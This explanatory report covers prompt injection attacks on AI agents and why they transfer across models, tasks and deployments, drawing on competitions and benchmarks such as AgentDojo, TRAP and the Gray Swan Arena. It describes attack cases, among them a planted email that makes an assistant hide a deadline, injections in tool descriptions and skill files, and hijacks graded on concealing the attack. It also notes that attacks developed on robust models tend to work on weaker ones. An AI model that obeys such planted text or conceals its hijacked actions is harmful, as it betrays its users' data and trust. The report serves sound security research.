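# Why prompt injection attacks generalize across agent deployments and models

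## What is a prompt injection attack, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model. The attacker puts instructions into text that the model will process, and the model carries them out even though the user never asked for them. The attack does the most damage when it targets AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as an email account, a web browser or a command line. A hijacked agent can forward private mail or move money, rather than just write something wrong or offensive as a chatbot would.

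Some planted instructions work on only one model in one application. Others also work with a different model, task or product, which security researchers call transfer. The more often attacks transfer, the more a company can learn about its email agent's security by testing attacks on its coding agent.

### One stream of text

An agent works in a loop. The developer's program gives the model the user's request, a list of tools and a record of everything that has happened so far, and the model replies with text. If the reply is a tool call, which names a tool and specifies its settings, the program runs the call, adds the result to the record and sends the model the updated record. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or the program reaches a step limit. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran web agents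 of this kind on copies of six popular sites, with a limit of 35 steps. At each step, the model received the task, the chat history, the addresses of the open pages and a text outline of the current page, and it replied with a browser action such as a click.

A language model receives the user's request and a stranger's web page as a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments in which it handles text). *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes models' vulnerability to prompt injection to the fact that they operate directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data.

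Developers wrap each stretch of text in role tags, which tell the model whether the words come from the system message (the application developer's standing rules), the user, a tool or the model's own earlier output. These tags help only if the model gives different roles different weight. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, whoever wrote it. They proposed that when instructions conflict, the system message should outrank the user, and the user should outrank anything a third party sends in through a tool. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives a slightly longer order: system, developer, user, tool. Tool outputs rank last because they "should inform but not command", as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) put it in *Prompt Injection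 as Role Confusion*. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, still contains a similar chain of command after the revision of October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

That rule is hard to follow because a model must still obey some lower-ranked instructions. One that never did would resist injection perfectly but be of little use. If the system message sets up a car-sales assistant and the user asks it to speak Spanish, the assistant should speak Spanish. Wallace and colleagues call such an instruction "aligned", and call an instruction "misaligned" if it opposes the higher-ranked ones or has nothing to do with them. For simplicity, they treated every instruction in web pages and other tool results as misaligned.

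The model learns to follow the ranking in training, and nothing in its architecture enforces it. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that providers train for this deliberately and that ordinary conversation data reinforces it, since the assistant in that data nearly always does what the system message asks. Learned behavior of this kind can fail on unfamiliar input. Ye and colleagues think it fails because models judge the source of a text by its style and overlook its tag.

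### A planted email

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a low-stakes scenario from a public attack competition that shows the whole attack sequence. A user asks an email assistant whether anything urgent has come in. The model calls the inbox tool, and the program returns a batch of messages. One concerns a contract deadline. Another looks like marketing, but its body was written by an attacker and contains instructions to mark the deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary.

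A model that follows the hierarchy treats the marketing email as content to summarize and includes the deadline in its summary. A hijacked model issues a tool call that marks the deadline email as read, the program executes it, and the user gets a summary that omits the deadline, the one important item. The attacker never accesses the account directly. The assistant has permission to take every one of these actions, and its user might well want it to mark an email as read on another day.

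In direct prompt injection, which came first, the person typing to the model supplies the hostile instruction, for instance to make an application reveal its developer's hidden prompt. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) credits earlier work by Perez and colleagues with showing that applications built on GPT-3 were open to this. It then extends the attack to indirect prompt injection, where the user is innocent and the instruction sits in material that the application fetches. The paper demonstrates such attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and purpose-built test applications. With Bing's sidebar in the Edge browser, text on a web page could affect the model even when it was invisible to human visitors. The attacker needs no connection to the victim's software and can leave the text where a search will find it or send it in an email.

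OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks now look more like social engineering, the manipulation con artists use on people, than like bare commands. Its example is a 2025 attack on ChatGPT, written as a routine office email, which worked half the time in testing when the user made one particular request.

### Injection and jailbreaking

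People often use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking as well, which Simon Willison (2024) objected to. Willison, a software developer, had named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack that slips hostile input into a database command. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* keeps his distinction. Prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted and untrusted text, and it exploits that joining, while jailbreaking tries to defeat the model's own safety rules.

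In the email case, the request breaks no safety rule. The assistant should mark messages as read when its user asks, and the only problem is that someone else asked. In a jailbreak, the request itself is objectionable, such as one for help with a phishing email, and it usually comes from the user. The two categories sometimes overlap. Ye and colleagues count some jailbreaks as injections, those where a user's message imitates a system message or the model's own words.

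Jailbreaks and prompt injections also differ in what an attack has to achieve. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) points out that automated jailbreaking methods search for text that makes a model generally more willing to comply, which is a matter of degree. A hijacking usually requires one specific tool call with the right details, and a very compliant model can still get the call wrong. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a plain instruction succeeded in 11.2% of attempts, the well-known jailbreak optimiser GCG in 23.0%, and a method designed for injection in 42.5%. Findings about how jailbreaks transfer between models are therefore a reason to check whether injections transfer in the same way, but only weak evidence that they do.

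### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that hijack the agent. Studies differ in what they count as an attempt and in what the agent must do for it to succeed.

Much of this research uses AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues with 97 user tasks and 629 injection cases in four suites: office workspace, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. Each case pairs a user's task with an attacker's, and a program determines the outcome by checking the final state of the simulated accounts. Later versions are larger (Chen and colleagues ran 949 cases), so two AgentDojo results may come from different sets of cases.

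Other researchers count successes differently. For example, in *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write ten injections for each case. They report both the share of individual injections that worked and the share of cases in which at least one of the ten worked.

| Study | One attempt | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues | One attack on one pairing of user task and attacker's task | The attacker's goal is met |
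| Korgul and colleagues | One run of a harmless task with one injection in the page | The agent clicks the planted button or link |
| Dziemian and colleagues | One chat in which a contestant tries a text | The agent does the harmful act and, in most scenarios, also conceals it |
| Yin and colleagues | One generated text, or ten for the same case | The agent fulfils the injected task |

Attack success rates in the competition ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model, while Korgul and colleagues reported rates from 13% to 43%. These figures don't show that the competition's models were safer, because the competition counted every contestant's failed drafts as attempts and set a stricter standard for success.

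The number of tries matters just as much. Against GPT-5.6-Terra, 18.3% of the single texts that Yin and colleagues tested succeeded, and at least one of ten tries succeeded in 45.0% of cases. If each try had an independent 18.3% chance, ten tries would succeed at least once in about 87% of cases. The lower figure means that successes are concentrated in some cases, while other cases resist all ten tries. This may be partly because the ten texts for a case resemble one another. But if some cases are simply easier to attack than others, the same attacks can succeed against two models that don't have much else in common.

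A failed attack is also ambiguous, because the model may have resisted the injection or tried to follow it and failed. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to hijack, and suggested that weak models often could not complete the attacker's task even when they tried. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo partly checks for this by also running the attackers' tasks as ordinary user requests, to see whether the agent can do them at all. Korgul and colleagues reduced the problem by using attacks that asked only for a click. Even so, LLaMA 4 Maverick's attack success rate of 17%, the second lowest of their six models, may partly reflect limited ability, since it completed only 22% of the harmless tasks.

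### The transfer rate

Korgul and colleagues define transfer as a fraction. The source is the model on which the attacks first succeeded, and the target is the model that faces them next:

transfer rate = attacks that succeed on both source and target ÷ attacks that succeed on the source

Suppose researchers try the same 100 attacks on two models. Twenty hijack model A, forty hijack model B, and sixteen hijack both. The transfer rate from A to B is 16 out of 20, or 80%. From B to A it is 16 out of 40, or 40%. Both rates count the same sixteen attacks, so they differ only because twice as many attacks work on B.

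Dividing by the number of successes on the source keeps the transfer rate from depending on how strong the attacks are. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes this argument for classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as images into categories. Some earlier work had used the joint probability, the share of all attacks that fool both systems, which would be 16% in the example. That share drops when the attacker is less skilled, even if successful attacks transfer just as often. The classifier definition also counts only inputs that both systems handle correctly before the attack. Korgul and colleagues' definition has no such requirement, so a target that is not capable enough to be hijacked lowers the transfer rate just as a resistant one does.

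Chance also affects transfer rates. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models those attacks had hijacked, many failed. A transfer rate of 50% might therefore mean that the target is as vulnerable to those attacks as the source, so the fair comparison is with the source's rerun rate. The study also reports a success rate for each target that pools attacks from all the source models, including the target itself. Because this rate covers a hand-picked set of strong attacks, it doesn't measure transfer between two particular models.

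### What changes, and what carries over

The task, the environment or the model can change between one use of an attack and the next. For the planted marketing email, the task changes if the user asks the same assistant to schedule a meeting. The environment changes if the email's text turns up in the files of a coding agent, which has different tools and is doing a different kind of work. The model changes if the email provider switches suppliers and leaves the rest alone. Experiments often change several of these at once. Chen and colleagues took attacks developed on GPT-5-nano in AgentDojo's banking suite and tested them on pairs of tasks from all four suites, mostly with other models, which they call cross-task transfer. If an attack failed in that test, the cause could be the task, the tools or the model.

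Studies also differ in what they transfer between models. The strictest test reuses the exact text of an attack, as Dziemian and colleagues did when they reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model in the competition. If the same words hijack two models, the models share a response to those words. A much looser test reuses only a technique. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the contestants' attempts into 27 strategies, such as forging the model's own reasoning, and two attacks that use the same strategy may share almost no wording. When a technique works on every model, people may have reworked it for each one, as the contestants were free to do.

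Yin and colleagues transferred a trained attacking model, which reads the details of each new case and writes a new injection for it. Without further training, the attacker trained against GPT-5.6-Terra hijacked GPT-6-Luna in 47.3% of cases within ten tries. This shows that skill at writing injections can transfer, but not whether any single text would have worked on both models. The distinction matters to defenders because a filter that recognises a known text will stop that text wherever it appears, but may do nothing against an attacker that writes a new one each time.

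## How often does an attack that hijacks one model hijack another?

Attacks that hijack a well-defended model usually work on weaker ones too, but few attacks that hijack a weak model also work on well-defended ones. The best evidence comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the competition that included the planted marketing email, and from Dziemian and colleagues' rerun of its winning texts.

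### The competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran the Arena for three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of those attempts, roughly one in 31, succeeded.

Each scenario begins partway through a conversation, after the user has asked for something harmless and the agent has started work. The next thing the agent reads has a gap for the attacker's text. Eighteen scenarios use agents that call tools such as a shopping or smart-home service, fifteen use coding agents, and eight use agents that operate a screen with mouse and keyboard. The harmful act always resembles the agent's current work, so an attacker might have to get a coding agent that is fixing a bug to add a backdoor. Contestants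 saw the models only under random aliases, so they could not pick a target by reputation.

In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the specified harmful action. Then a language model graded the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including that the reply gave no sign of the attack. The threshold was 7 on every criterion. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the grader.

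Contestants had advantages that real attackers rarely have. They could read the whole conversation before writing an attack, knew the exact action they had to trigger, and could retry without limit. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally screen some models' inputs, and most models ran with step-by-step reasoning disabled. But each attack had only one turn to work. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. This is true with respect to the attacker's knowledge but not skill, because a better attacker would succeed more often than the average contestant.

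Attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of about 12,000 attempts) and most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of about 19,600). Contestants hijacked Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the two main rounds, and Gemini in all 37. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so contestants did not seem to be running out of attacks that worked. A model's resistance correlated more with who developed it than with its general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, yet attacks on Kimi succeeded 4.8% of the time, a little over half Gemini's rate.

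### Rerunning the winning texts

To test transfer, Dziemian and colleagues kept up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once on the 13 original models and on two additions, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without reasoning. Models that cannot process images got a slightly smaller set. Of the attacks, 53% worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. These rates are far higher than those in the competition because every attack had already worked on at least one model.

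Sorting the attacks by the model they had originally hijacked shows how lopsided transfer is:

| Model the attacks had hijacked | Attacks | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% (rerun on the source) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Above 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Above 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

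Even the 2.5% rate for Opus overstates how often other models' attacks hijacked it. About 67 attacks succeeded, and at least 22 of them must have been Opus's own attacks working a second time. So at most about 45 of the other 2,635 attacks, or under 2%, hijacked it. An attack that works on Qwen3 VL has a fair chance of working on Nova but almost none of working on Opus.

Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks that get past strong safety training exploit a basic weakness in how language models follow instructions, one that most models share. They think attacks that beat vulnerable models often rely on simpler tricks that better-trained models have learned to ignore. Dziemian (2026) concludes in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that "if an attacker cracks the most robust model, they likely crack everything."

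The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports the same one-way pattern in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. It also suggests that shared weaknesses in instruction-following could explain why some near-identical attack texts worked across many scenarios and models. CAISI helped analyze the original experiment, and its report adds no new measurements.

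The explanation is plausible, but the transfer results alone don't establish it. The "source" is the model that an attack hijacked, which may not be the model its writer had in mind. A contestant who found an attack that worked on Gemini could paste it into a chat with Opus. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that contestants could adapt successful attacks from one model for use on others, and that this may inflate transfer. If many of the Opus attacks began that way, they had already worked on another model before they were counted as attacks on Opus.

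The 44 Opus attacks also come from a small part of the competition, since Opus resisted attack in most scenarios. If the scenarios where it failed were easy to attack on every model, attacks written for them would transfer well whatever weakness they exploited. The small number of attacks matters less, because although the measured rate of 44% could easily be 15 points too high or too low, an error that size would hardly explain the gap from the 0% measured in the other direction. A harder problem is that weak models are vulnerable to more attacks of every kind, which would produce some asymmetry even if all attacks exploited the same flaw.

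### The 2025 competition

Gray Swan had seen the same pattern in its Agent Red Teaming competition of March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts got an agent to break its rules, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Contestants could type their attacks directly to the agent or hide them in material it read. Hidden attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks.

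Zou and colleagues then chose 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. A single try made models break their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten tries did so in nearly all scenarios for most models. Two of the 19, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, had not been in the competition, so no contestant could have adjusted an attack to suit them. Attacks worked on these two models as well, whatever role copying between models played in the competition.

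When the researchers sorted the results by source, attacks on robust models again transferred best. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. Likewise, in the later Arena, attacks on only one other model, Sonnet 4.5, also worked on Opus more than a tenth of the time. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer between models.

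This supports the Arena's findings less strongly than it appears to, because the 2025 collection mixes indirect injections with attacks typed by the user, and some of its goals, such as producing prohibited content, are closer to jailbreaking. Gray Swan also ran both competitions, and several researchers worked on both papers.

### Optimised attacks that stay in the family

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reported a much less alarming result in June 2026. The researchers used GCG, the jailbreak optimiser, to generate injections against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in AgentDojo. They kept injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B at least some of the time and tried them unchanged on seven other models, using 20 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's task and counting each try separately.

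Some of these attacks targeted a single pairing, while others were universal attacks built to work on many tasks. The universal attacks succeeded in 47.5% of attempts on Qwen3-4B, and still succeeded in 36.0% on Qwen3-32B and 29.6% on Qwen3-235B, which has almost sixty times as many parameters as the source model. Outside the Qwen family, both types nearly always failed, with success rates below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 7.7% for universal attacks and 1.9% for the others. The study concludes that differences in architecture and training limit transfer more than differences in size do.

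This conclusion is narrow because the transfer test used only GCG and only one source model, which was very small. The study also tested TAP, a method in which a language model writes injections and revises them based on the target's responses. TAP did nearly twice as well as GCG on Qwen3-4B, and a universal TAP injection lost little effectiveness on travel-booking tasks that it had not been optimised for. But the study did not test TAP's injections from Qwen on other models, so the headline transfer result does not cover fluent, machine-written attacks.

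Even when TAP developed attacks directly against GPT-5, fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded. The transfer rate below 2% therefore partly reflects GPT-5's general resistance, and developing the attacks on another model lowers their success against GPT-5 by less than a comparison with Qwen's 47.5% suggests.

The study does support one part of the Arena researchers' explanation. Its researchers read TAP's successful injections and found that those for Qwen mostly claimed authority and demanded obedience. GPT-5 tended to ignore such demands and carry on with the user's task. The injections that hijacked it looked like ordinary document content, or presented the attacker's action as a step that the user's request required. The attacks on the weak model therefore differed in kind from those on the strong one, and in this study the source of each attack is certain.

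### Swapping the model inside a coding agent

In most of these experiments, each model runs in one fixed setup. *QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) showed how much the setup can matter. They simulated five commercial coding agents using the products' leaked system messages and tool lists, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the model. They put the attack in a tool's description, the text an agent reads to learn what the tool does, to make the agent run a harmful command whatever the user had asked for. They ran 100 trials per agent, combining each of ten commands with ten user requests. Then they replaced Claude with three other models and changed nothing else.

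| Simulated agent | Claude Sonnet 4 (source) | GPT-5 | Grok-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 95% | 95% | 14% | 23% |
| Cursor | 92% | 61% | 52% | 21% |
| Trae | 89% | 29% | 24% | 2% |
| Copilot | 85% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Windsurf | 73% | 15% | 13% | 34% |

The average attack success rate fell from 87% on Claude to 26% on the other three models, but the drop varied widely between simulations. Switching from Claude to GPT-5 left the success rate unchanged in the Cline simulation but reduced it to zero in the Copilot one, so a single transfer rate from Claude to GPT-5 would mean little. The most vulnerable of the three replacements was GPT-5 in Cline but Gemini in Windsurf.

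Xie and colleagues attribute the Copilot result to formatting. Copilot's prompt runs all the tool descriptions together in one line, and they think the attack had become tuned to how Claude reads that format. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result. The attack descriptions also differed between agents, so some of the variation may come from the descriptions rather than the agents.

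The same attacks also worked on the real products, in half of the trials on average. The success rate was 72% on Trae and 41% on Copilot, compared with 89% and 85% in simulation. The researchers attributed the drop to defences they could not see and to differences between their simulations and the products.

### Human and machine authors

A machine can learn to attack one company's model in ways that work on others, although the Arena and the June study, taken alone, could suggest that only attacks written by people transfer. In work from autumn 2026, an attacker model that Yin and colleagues trained against GPT-5.6-Terra also hijacked six models it had never trained on. Its success within ten tries ranged from 21.8% of cases on Gemini-3.6-flash to 95.4% on DeepSeek-v4-flash-0731. On five of the six, a standard fixed injection scored zero, and so did the same attacker before training, almost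 without exception. In these tests, the attacker's skill transferred rather than a fixed text.

An attacker's skill also transfers unevenly between models. One attacker trained against the older GPT-4o-mini did well against that model but still failed against frontier models. Transfer was easier between closely related models. Yin and colleagues' attacker for Muse-Spark-1.2, a Meta model, succeeded within ten tries in 82.3% of cases on that model and in 73.9% on its successor, although Meta had reported that the successor resisted injection better.

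Machine-generated attacks can also work on other models without rewriting. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tested poisoned skill files, which are instruction files that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. After a program refined the files against one model, they hijacked each of the other models tested in 79% to 97% of attempts. All the test cases had passed a screening on the source model, which tends to raise success rates, but simpler attacks that went through the same screening had much more variable success rates. The researchers infer that the files exploit something about how agents use skills rather than the quirks of one model.

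*SEAL* (2026) most directly challenges the June study. It also used small open models as sources, optimising text hidden in tool descriptions, and one of its two types of attack remained effective on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. Optimised attacks can evidently transfer to frontier models even when the source model is small. Attacks from a Qwen model also transferred well to Meta's Llama models, but those from Llama did worse on Qwen. The Llama models were generally easier to hijack, so this matches the asymmetry seen in the Arena, but among small models and without human contestants.

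The failure of the GCG attacks probably has more to do with their form. GCG surrounds the attacker's instruction with strings of mostly unrelated words, chosen to push one particular model towards compliance, and there is little reason to expect another model to react to them in the same way. An email that looks like a real invoice relies on the assistant reading it as an invoice, which any useful assistant must do. In a rough comparison on Gemini models, contestants' texts, taken from all the source models, worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% of the time, while GCG's universal strings worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash 7.7% of the time. The models, tasks and source models all differ, so the size of the gap means little, but its direction is consistent with this explanation.

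Attacks usually transfer best from strong models to weak ones, but there are exceptions. *NameTrap* (2026) studied a related attack in which misleading variable names lead a coding agent to write code with a security hole. This isn't prompt injection, because the attacker plants no instruction. In 68 of 261 combinations of source model, target model and coding agent, the misleading names worked better on the target than on the source. Names generated with the small Qwen-3.5-4B fooled that model 20% of the time and a much larger Qwen model every time. This may be because the larger model was better at picking up the hint, in which case its extra ability helped the attacker.

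### Newer models

The most successful attacks of 2025 work much less often against some newer models. In late 2025, a single strong attack from a Gray Swan benchmark hijacked Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, rising to 63% with 100 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Rates for competitors such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 went as high as 92%. By mid-2026, Claude models resisted nearly everything in the 2025 Agent Red Teaming collection, TechFeed reports, so Anthropic replaced it with a benchmark developed with Gray Swan and the British and American institutes. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that work across a wide range of settings.

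Because the attacks are fixed, the new benchmark shows how well existing attack texts work on new models. In Anthropic's July 2026 results, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 16.5% for Muse Spark, and between 20.0% and 43.9% for the three versions of GPT-5.6. Attacks that have succeeded broadly in the past therefore still work on many current models, at rates that differ more than twentyfold.

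Claude's lead may be partly due to the attack data Anthropic receives. Gray Swan gives each participating company the Arena attacks on its own models and on open models to help it build defences. Only Anthropic receives the attacks that hijacked Claude, which transferred most widely. If Anthropic trains on them, its models learn from the most general attacks, while OpenAI and Meta learn from attacks more specific to their own models. Gray Swan holds some attacks back to keep the benchmark fair, but these could still resemble the ones it shares.

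An automated attacker can bias a comparison in the other direction. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests with Shade, Gray Swan's attacking agent. Shade learned partly from techniques collected in the company's competitions and trained against Claude models. It attacked the new model at 85 points in recorded sessions of coding and personal assistants. The report advises caution in comparing its results across models, partly because of that training. A model unlike Claude might do well against Shade simply because the attacks Shade learned on Claude don't transfer to it.

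## Is the overlap between models larger than chance and differing weakness would produce?

A transfer rate depends both on how often attacks work on the target in general and on how much the attacks that work on it overlap with those that work on the source. If almost half of all attacks work on a model, almost half of a randomly picked batch will "transfer" to it. To separate the two factors, researchers need to test every model on the same attacks and keep the failures as well as the successes. The Arena's collection contains only attacks that had worked at least once, but TRAP, the web-agent benchmark by Korgul and colleagues, has the full record of successes and failures.

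### One set of attacks, six agents

Korgul and colleagues wrote 18 harmless tasks, three for each of six copied websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. They paired each task with 35 injections, making 630 pairs. The injections combine seven principles of human persuasion, such as authority and scarcity, with five techniques known to work on language models, such as planting fake reasoning steps. Each injection appears where an ordinary user of the site could write, such as in a review, and includes a button or link. The attack succeeds if the agent clicks it. Six models each ran all 630 pairs once, and the attack succeeded in 948 of the 3,780 runs.

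GPT-5 clicked in 80 pairs (13%) and DeepSeek-R1 in 273 (43%). The table gives the percentage of each model's hijackings that recurred on each of the other models, with the least vulnerable models first.

| Source (hijackings) | GPT-5 | LLaMA 4 Maverick | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (80) | – | 74 | 90 | 81 | 79 | 89 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick (104) | 57 | – | 78 | 68 | 72 | 77 |
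| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (128) | 56 | 63 | – | 70 | 72 | 84 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (171) | 38 | 42 | 52 | – | 67 | 76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (192) | 33 | 39 | 48 | 60 | – | 76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (273) | 26 | 29 | 39 | 48 | 53 | – |
| *Expected by chance* | 13 | 17 | 20 | 27 | 30 | 43 |

Korgul and colleagues conclude that the injections that hijack the strongest model are roughly a subset of those that hijack weaker ones. An attacker could therefore develop attacks on the most robust agent and expect them to work on the rest.

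### What chance would produce

The bottom row and the other chance figures in this section are this report's own calculations from the paper's totals and transfer rates. If the models failed independently, the transfer rate to a target would equal the target's own attack success rate, whatever the source model.

If GPT-5 and R1 failed independently, they would share about 35 pairs (630 × 12.7% × 43.3%). The published transfer rate of 88.8% from GPT-5 to R1 means they shared 71, twice as many. The rate from R1 to GPT-5 must then be 71 out of 273, or 26%, as the paper reports.

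The difference between 89% and 26% only reflects the unequal totals. If the models failed independently, the figures would have been 43% and 13%, which have the same ratio.

Comparing attacks from different source models on the same target is more informative. Attacks that hijacked GPT-5 were more likely to also hijack Claude (90%) than attacks that hijacked R1 (39%). If success against one model were unrelated to success against another, both figures would be about 20%.

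Every pair of models in TRAP shares 1.75 to 4.5 times as many hijackings as chance predicts, and the excess is larger across all six models. Of the 80 attacks that hijacked GPT-5, 8 failed on Claude, 9 on R1, 15 on GPT-OSS, 17 on Gemini and 21 on LLaMA. Those failures total 70, so even if each involved a different attack, at least ten attacks hijacked all six models. If hijackings were independent across models, the expected number would be about 0.1.

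*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar count, the smallest number of distinct attacks needed to break a chosen share of a group of models. It argues that success rates and transfer rates cannot distinguish a group with shared weaknesses from a diverse one. In one test, the researchers trained 20 handwritten-digit classifiers on labels from the same teacher model. Fewer attacks were then needed to break most of the group, although each classifier on its own was about as easy to attack as before.

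Chance can't explain TRAP's overlap, but some ordinary causes can explain part of it. Attacks using buttons worked far better than those using links, and they account for 77 of GPT-5's hijackings and 191 of R1's. If half the 630 pairs used buttons and the two models failed independently within each half, we would expect 47 shared pairs rather than 35. The choice of button or link, a feature of the web page that is the same for every model, would then account for about a third of the excess overlap.

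Other features of the cases may explain more of the overlap. Suppose half the injections were placed where no agent ever read them, and the two models failed independently on the rest. That alone would double the overlap expected by chance, and GPT-5 and R1 would share 69 pairs, almost exactly the observed number. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same assumption predicts only 33 shared pairs for GPT-5 and Claude, which actually shared 72.

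### Strength against resistance

A simple model covers all such causes. Each attack has a strength *s*, each language model has a resistance *r*, and an attack succeeds whenever *s* is greater than *r*. Any attack that beats one language model then beats every less resistant one. Transfer from a more resistant model to a less resistant one would therefore be 100%, and transfer the other way would equal the number of attacks that beat the more resistant model divided by the number that beat the less resistant one.

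The overlap in TRAP is fairly close to perfect nesting, where every attack that succeeds on one model also succeeds on all more vulnerable models. Of the attacks that succeed on one model, 67% to 90% also succeed on a more vulnerable one, depending on the pair. From R1 to the less vulnerable GPT-5, the transfer rate is 26%, and perfect nesting would give 29%. On a scale where 0% is chance overlap and 100% is perfect nesting, the 15 model pairs fall between 53% and 87%.

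Common measures of agreement can hide this. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared the errors of people and image classifiers using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level and 1 means complete agreement. The kappa for GPT-5 and R1 is only 0.26, but their totals are so unequal (80 and 273) that it would be only 0.32 even if all 80 were among the 273.

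The nesting need not be perfect, because agents behave partly at random. The Rasch model, a standard tool for scoring exams, turns the strict rule into a probability:

probability of hijacking = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s − r))

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) explains that in a Rasch model, an attack's chance of success depends only on the difference between its strength and the target model's resistance. An attack succeeds half the time when the two are equal and 88% of the time when its strength is two units higher. Strong attacks will therefore sometimes fail on weak models, as they did in TRAP.

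This model also predicts the Arena's main result, that attacks on robust models transfer widely and attacks on vulnerable ones do not. But it does not specify what makes an attack strong, which could be a deep flaw in how language models follow instructions or just the placement of a button. Geirhos and colleagues warn that making the same errors is necessary for two systems to share a strategy, but not sufficient. For example, two sorting programs can always return the same list while using different algorithms.

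Dziemian and colleagues explain the Arena result by proposing that attacks on robust models exploit a more basic kind of weakness. They may be right, but the result doesn't require this explanation, because their transfer matrix would look much the same if the attacks differed only in strength. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* suggests using transferability as a proxy for attack strength. That is reasonable for ranking attacks, but if "strong" means that an attack hijacks many models, its strength can't explain why it does so.

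Researchers who study ordinary mistakes can also check whether two models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer or were built on the same base. This check doesn't work for hijackings, because all hijacked agents take the particular action the attacker asked for.

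### Where one scale is not enough

The strength of an attack and the resistance of a model don't fully explain which attacks succeed. The attacks that work best differ somewhat from model to model, and the ranking of models by resistance changes somewhat with the collection of attacks used.

In TRAP, appeals to authority worked most often on R1 and GPT-OSS, while the injections that worked on GPT-5 mostly claimed that others, or GPT-5 itself, had already clicked. A fake policy notice placed among restaurant reviews worked on R1 but not on GPT-5, although a role-playing injection in an email did work on GPT-5. Differences like these rest on few cases (GPT-5's 80 hijackings are spread over 35 injections), so some are probably noise.

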